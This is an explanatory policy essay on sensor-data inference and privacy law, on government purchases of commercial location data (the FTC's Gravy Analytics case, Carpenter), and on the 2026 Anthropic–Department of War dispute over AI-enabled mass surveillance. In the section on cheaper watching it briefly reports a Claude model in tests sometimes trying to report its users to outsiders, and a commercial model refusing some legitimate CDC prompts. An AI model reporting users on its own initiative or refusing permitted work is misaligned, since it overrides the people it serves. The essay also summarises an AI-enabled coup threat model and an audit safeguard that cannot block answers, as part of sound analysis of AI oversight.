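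Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut adopted protections for neural data in 2024 or 2025, but these laws are narrower than they sound. California's definition covers measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Montana's excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as breathing rate and pupil size. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system, and Colorado's covers only data used to identify someone. None of these laws would cover a watch that infers stress from a pulse, though several could cover a headset that detects it from brain waves. Meta's wristband is a borderline case because it measures muscles, which are controlled by nerves outside the brain.

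Congress has not closed this gap, and as of 29 November 2026 Bonnett still described consumer wearables as outside HIPAA. Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act, introduced in November 2025, would extend protections similar to HIPAA's to health apps and wearables. The MIND Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the FTC study how to regulate neural data. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

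The EU's GDPR gives special protection to information about health, sexual orientation, religion and several other subjects. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers facts that someone can only deduce. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and published the declarations online with the name of each person's partner. The declarations did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but a partner's name could reveal it, so the Court applied the protection.

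The Court later held, in a 2023 case about Meta, that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In October 2024, it ruled that an online order for non-prescription medicines counts as health data even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. A company that infers depression from watch data therefore cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its model is often wrong. An early draft of the Commission's 2025 reform would have restricted special protection to data that directly reveal sensitive information, but the published proposal left out this restriction.

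Even step counts reveal something about illness, as StepFM showed, so a strict reading of the Court's approach could make every step counter a processor of health data. Companies would then need explicit consent or another exception even if they never tried to infer an illness. A narrower reading would apply only once someone used the steps to infer health. That would be easier to follow but would leave the raw data less protected until then.

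Health laws also don't cover some of the traits that sensors reveal best. Of the yes-or-no traits, SensorFM best predicted whether someone had a job, which is neither a health condition nor one of the GDPR's special categories. The GDPR's ordinary rules still apply in Europe, but an American company could infer unemployment from watch data under much looser rules.

### Consenting to an inference nobody has thought of

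Most of these laws rely on consent, which is easiest to give when a person knows how their data will be used. With a foundation model, the company collecting the data may not know this itself, because it may decide years later to infer a new trait from them. The person who agreed to the collection could not have weighed the consequences of an inference that nobody had yet proposed.

Companies could in principle solve this problem by asking for consent again for every new trait. But Google tested SensorFM on 35 traits in one paper, so someone with several devices could soon face hundreds of requests, and many people would probably accept them without reading them. GM's dealerships also illustrate the risk of having a company ask for consent when it profits from getting it.

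Better consent forms also cannot stop a company from using some customers' answers to make inferences about others. Suppose a company surveys 1,500 customers about smoking, fits a predictor to their answers and applies it to five million others. For each person who answered, it can then make inferences about more than 3,300 who didn't. If one volunteer withdraws, the predictor hardly changes. Those who declined the survey can avoid the inference only if the company asks their permission before scoring them, or if they can keep their sensor data from it.

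People can still give meaningful consent to unknown inferences if they know how the results may be used. A patient who donates records for research on heart disease does not need to know which pattern the researchers will find, as long as the findings cannot affect her insurance. The GDPR's preamble likewise allows people to consent to whole areas of scientific research, because researchers often cannot specify every purpose in advance. Consenting to data use that will "improve our products" protects people much less, because the product could be a better sleep alarm or a driver rating for insurers.

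### The case for wide research use

Strict limits on new inferences would also prevent useful ones. SleepFM-2 learned to predict future illnesses from sleep recordings that laboratories had made for other purposes, sometimes years earlier. Asking every patient for consent again would have been expensive, and some had presumably moved or died. Researchers also need large groups to study conditions that few people have, as Google's results for cardiovascular disease showed.

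Relying on volunteers can make a model worse for the people who are least likely to volunteer. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a company's customers, and 20% of them agree to research, compared with 60% of everyone else. Their share of the data falls to

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 3.6%.

With more data from Black women, Apple's researchers could find out how much less accurate their pregnancy predictions are for this group.

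These are good reasons to let researchers reuse data, but not to let companies use the results on individuals as they like. Washington's law offers one way to separate the two. It exempts public-interest research if the researchers publish their work or submit it to peer review, and if an independent ethics board approves and monitors it. The GM order's exception for product development does not require such a board. Researchers could also compute results inside a secure system and take out only averages and tested models. A company that wanted to apply one of those models to its customers would then have to ask their permission, when it could tell them exactly what it meant to infer.

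## Governments and the concentration of power

A government agency can buy records of where people have been, and may not need to ask those people, their phone company or a judge. The best-documented seller is Gravy Analytics, an American broker of phone location data whose subsidiary Venntel sold to government agencies. The FTC's December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*, describes how the trade worked.

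### From a cashback app to a federal agency

Collection starts when an app asks to use the phone's location. One of Gravy's suppliers submitted a sample consent screen that began "Let's get you some cash" and promised to show nearby stores and offers, but did not mention brokers or governments. Apps and advertising marketplaces passed on each position with the time and the phone's advertising ID, a code that lets marketers recognise the same device. Gravy bought the records from suppliers, some of which had bought them from others. It claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones, or about 17 per phone, and asked for coordinates precise to about a metre.

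Gravy sold the location data to businesses, and Venntel sold it to public agencies and their contractors. As *FTC acts against companies allegedly tracking and selling location data illegally* (Burke, 2024) reports, Venntel's customers included the FBI, the tax service (IRS), the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Department of Homeland Security. They could draw a line around a place and list the devices that had entered it, or follow a single device continuously. Venntel replaced the advertising ID with its own code but also offered a tool that converted the code back. In its marketing, Venntel described following one "VIP Device" for 90 days and finding where the user slept and worked and which other government buildings they visited.

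Gravy also sold inferences. It sorted phones into more than 1,100 groups, such as "New Parents/Expecting", "Political Activist" and "Likely Republican Voter", and claimed that over 250 million devices had at least one label. For one customer, it listed the phones seen at particular churches and how often each had been there. Gravy derived these inferences mainly from the places and events people had visited, which required no foundation model. The complaint gives no accuracy figures, but Gravy could presumably have mislabeled a reporter who covered Republican rallies as a supporter.

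The FTC accused the companies of selling data about visits to sensitive places and of failing to check that people had consented. It treated Gravy's sale of sensitive inferences as a separate violation, which goes further than its later order against GM. The settlement the FTC announced required the companies to delete their old location data and any products developed from them, unless people had consented or the data no longer identified anyone or revealed anything sensitive. It also barred them from selling data about visits to places such as clinics, churches, union offices and shelters.

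But the FTC's final order of January 2025 kept the ban's exception for limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. The list of sensitive places that the FTC announced leaves out homes and ordinary workplaces, which were the main clues the Swiss agents used to put names to location records.

In the same month, news broke that hackers had stolen terabytes of location data from Gravy. The data came from thousands of apps, including Tinder, Candy Crush and several pregnancy trackers, as Radway and colleagues recount. Gravy can't delete the thieves' copies, and no exception or contract limits who may use them.

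### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Investigators obtained the phone records of Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant does. The records covered 127 days and contained 12,898 positions, each accurate only to the area around a phone mast. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that obtaining such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the government generally needs a warrant. The Court reasoned that people do not give up their privacy merely because a phone company holds the data.

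At 17 signals a day, Gravy's data would contain about 2,200 positions for the same period, a sixth as many as Carpenter's records. But Gravy's positions would show which building he was in.

Agencies have nevertheless concluded that they may buy such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in a 2021 memo that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. The reasoning is that the government compels nobody when it buys what any company can buy. A 1986 law restricts when phone companies may voluntarily give customer records to the government, but it does not cover a broker that got similar records from apps.

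Critics reply that the Court was concerned with how much the records reveal, which does not depend on whether the government demanded them or paid for them. The Gravy complaint also weakens the idea that phone users chose to let their location data be sold, since many had agreed to something quite different. *Carpenter* did not deal with purchases, and much of the later litigation has concerned data that police demanded, as when they ask Google for a list of the phones near a crime scene.

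In April 2024, the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped government agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Montana adopted a similar rule for its own agencies in 2025.

Federal agencies have continued to buy commercial data. In September 2025, 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was buying access to a tool that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of phones. In January 2026, the agency asked companies how advertising technology and location data could support its investigations. In March, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to senators that the bureau buys commercially available data.

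### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Purchased data were also central to a dispute between Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept these two.

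Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

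The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

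Both sides could be describing the law correctly, because they may have meant different things by "surveillance". According to Fortune (2026), the government has often claimed that it may legally buy and analyse commercial data on citizens in bulk. If that claim is correct, a contract for "all lawful uses" would permit this, even if the department never did anything it would call mass surveillance.

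Accounts of the negotiations suggest that Anthropic and the department disagreed over the department's wish to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* cites anonymous sources who said the data included locations, browsing histories and credit card transactions. Anthropic was reportedly willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise about the commercial data. In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data" (The Decoder). These accounts are weaker evidence than the court's findings because they come from unnamed people and one of the parties.

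On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War at about the same time. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract permits all lawful purposes but not "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After criticism, the two sides added a clause on 2 March that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially acquired personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement.

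Tech Policy Press points out that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken the new clause. An analyst who searches a huge dataset for foreign agents will also process records about Americans, and the department could argue that this was incidental. Critics quoted by Fortune worried that the department could later change the policies the contract relied on. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it.

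Anthropic challenged its designation in two courts because the government had used two laws. In California, the district court ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. In Washington, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other law. The panel found that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November.

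These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms. They will not settle whether the government may buy location data or use an AI model to analyse the data.

### Does cheaper watching concentrate power?

A broader argument underlies the dispute. It has four steps and concerns what happens when a state no longer needs many people to watch its population.

1. Watching a population used to take a great many people.
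2. AI agents can do much of that work at very little cost.
3. Human watchers can refuse or leak, and agents may do neither.
4. Whoever controls the agents can therefore single out opponents early, before they have organised.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need.

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, or about one employee or informant for every 60 people. The Stasi still could not read everything it collected.

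The Swiss experiment by Thees and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far the cost of identifying people has fallen. In one day, Gravy tracked 306,648 devices at post offices and veterans' offices in four states. At $2.24 each, agents could try to name all their owners for about $690,000. If the Swiss success rates held, they would produce about 128,000 correct names and 7,000 wrong ones. American records and public registers differ from Swiss ones, so the results could be quite different. But cost would no longer be the main obstacle for a government. To act on the names, it would still need police officers to make arrests and judges to hold trials.

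The claim about refusing and leaking is less certain. Most Stasi employees did neither, so human conscience was never a reliable protection, but it has mattered at times. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Much of what the public knows about the department's interest in commercial data also comes from people who talked to reporters.

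AI models can refuse requests too. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. In Anthropic's tests that year, a Claude model sometimes tried to report apparent wrongdoing by its users to outsiders. But whether a model refuses depends on how its developers trained it, and a government can choose another model or retrain one whose weights are freely available. Every copy of a model might also comply with an order that some people in a workforce of a hundred thousand would refuse.

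Evidence on whether surveillance technology weakens opposition comes mainly from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined data on protests with local governments' contracts for facial recognition. After unrest, local authorities bought more of the technology. Because protests often die down by themselves, comparing unrest before and after a purchase could not show whether the technology worked. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what a local government bought earlier. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The companies that won these contracts later developed more software for both government and commercial customers.

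The study is good evidence that AI surveillance can help a government suppress protest, but it does not show how. The police may have identified organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they saw the cameras. China also has censorship and few independent courts, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. The study covers cameras, not agents that search purchased phone data.

Governments can often single out opponents early from the meetings they attend, without having to read their intentions, which sensors do badly. Someone who organises a movement has to meet people, and a list of the phones at three successive meetings would probably include the organisers. Gravy offered to list the devices present at an event, and the FTC gives the example of a private event for a political cause.

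### Errors, laws, rivals and encryption

A system that used one clue to identify organisers could flag far more innocent people than organisers, though requiring a second clue could reduce these errors. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 organisers, and a system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If people also had to match a second, independent clue with the same error rates, 810 organisers and about 1,000 other people would remain on the list. In practice, two clues from the same phone would rarely be independent, so more innocent people would remain.

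That list would be useless as evidence in a fair trial. It might be good enough for a government that wants to refuse people jobs, passports or permits, because the errors harm the people wrongly flagged rather than the government. Mistakes could even help such a government if they made everyone more cautious. High error rates therefore protect people most where courts and officials still have to justify what they do to each person.

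Legal limits are conditional in the same way. US law restricts military involvement in domestic policing, and *Carpenter* restricts what investigators can demand. But the agencies considered most of the purchases described above lawful, and a government that wants to abuse its power may change a law or ignore it.

Rival institutions are harder to get around, because one person rarely controls all of them. The FTC acted against a company that supplied the FBI, Montana restricted its own police, and a federal judge ruled against the president. But the appeals court largely deferred to the department. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted the harm to "a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war. Rivals can also use the same tools. Journalists bought location data from a broker and used it to identify military and law enforcement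 officers. But a government can combine such data with tax, border and police records that its critics cannot buy.

Encryption protects messages and stored records, but it does not stop an app from selling its users' locations. Phone users can cut off this source of data by denying apps access to their location or deleting the advertising ID. But the phone company still knows roughly where the phone is, and cameras can still record the faces of people who leave their phones at home.

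### The same tools in the public interest

People can also use location data to save lives and hold officials to account. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC bought phone location data to study how people moved. Police can find a missing hiker from the last position of the hiker's phone. In 2020, the investigative group Bellingcat used phone and travel records bought on Russia's black market to identify the security agents who had followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before he was poisoned. A complete ban on trading or analysing such data would have made at least some of this work harder.

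However, most of these uses don't require an agency to hold records of everyone's movements under a persistent code. An epidemiologist can work with the number of trips between districts. A search for a missing person concerns one phone, and US law already lets phone companies disclose its location in an emergency without a warrant. Bellingcat did need records about individuals, but its purpose was to expose a state, so its work doesn't justify letting governments buy more of them.

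The harder cases are crimes without a suspect, such as a series of arson attacks. Investigators may have no better lead than a phone that was near every fire. To find it, they have to search the records of many innocent people. A strict ban on buying such records would make some of these crimes harder to solve unless the police had another lawful way to run the search.

### Which link each remedy breaks

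| Remedy | Link it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and deletion rules | From app to broker | Security exceptions and stolen copies |
| Purchase ban | From broker to agency | Private buyers and data the state already holds |
| Warrant | From agency to a person's records | Broad warrants and judges who rarely refuse |
| Audit log | None directly, but it can expose misuse | Logs that no outsider reads |
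| Refusal by an AI developer | From records to inferences | Other developers and freely available models |

A purchase ban is the most direct answer to the Venntel case. It would prevent the agency from receiving the records, so nobody would have to trust its promises about how it will use them. The ban would have to cover contractors, since Venntel also sold to them. It wouldn't stop private groups from buying location data, as one did to expose a Catholic priest's visits to places associated with gay people, forcing him to resign.

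When AI agents replace the people who could refuse to carry out a search, a warrant requirement still leaves a judge who can refuse to approve it. An agency that needs a judge's approval for each suspect can't search a whole population just because it has the computing power. The arson investigators could ask which phones were near all the fires and receive data on only those phones. This works only if judges look closely at how many people a search covers, and a government could make that difficult by using agents to write thousands of convincing applications.

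An audit log records who searched for whom and when. It could expose an official who looked up a political rival, as long as someone outside the agency reads it. Outsiders may not have that access. For example, the version of Claude made for national security work has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot stop the model from answering. An audit log would be a much stronger check if an inspector general or a congressional committee could read it than if it stayed within the agency.

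AI developers can refuse to let customers use their models to turn scattered records into statements about a person. Anthropic's restriction was weak in practice because it existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. OpenAI runs its models for the department only in the cloud, with its own automated checks and security-cleared staff, so it has a better chance of noticing a violation. It would then have to act against its own customer and risk a response like the one Anthropic received.

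There is also a democratic objection to relying on companies to set the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Voters did not elect the managers of Anthropic or OpenAI, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something voters want. The objection is strong, but it assumes that the law already sets the limits. For purchased location data, the law largely doesn't, and until Congress closes that gap, a supplier's terms may be the only restriction. The government can also escape those terms by switching suppliers, and the department had a new one within about a day.
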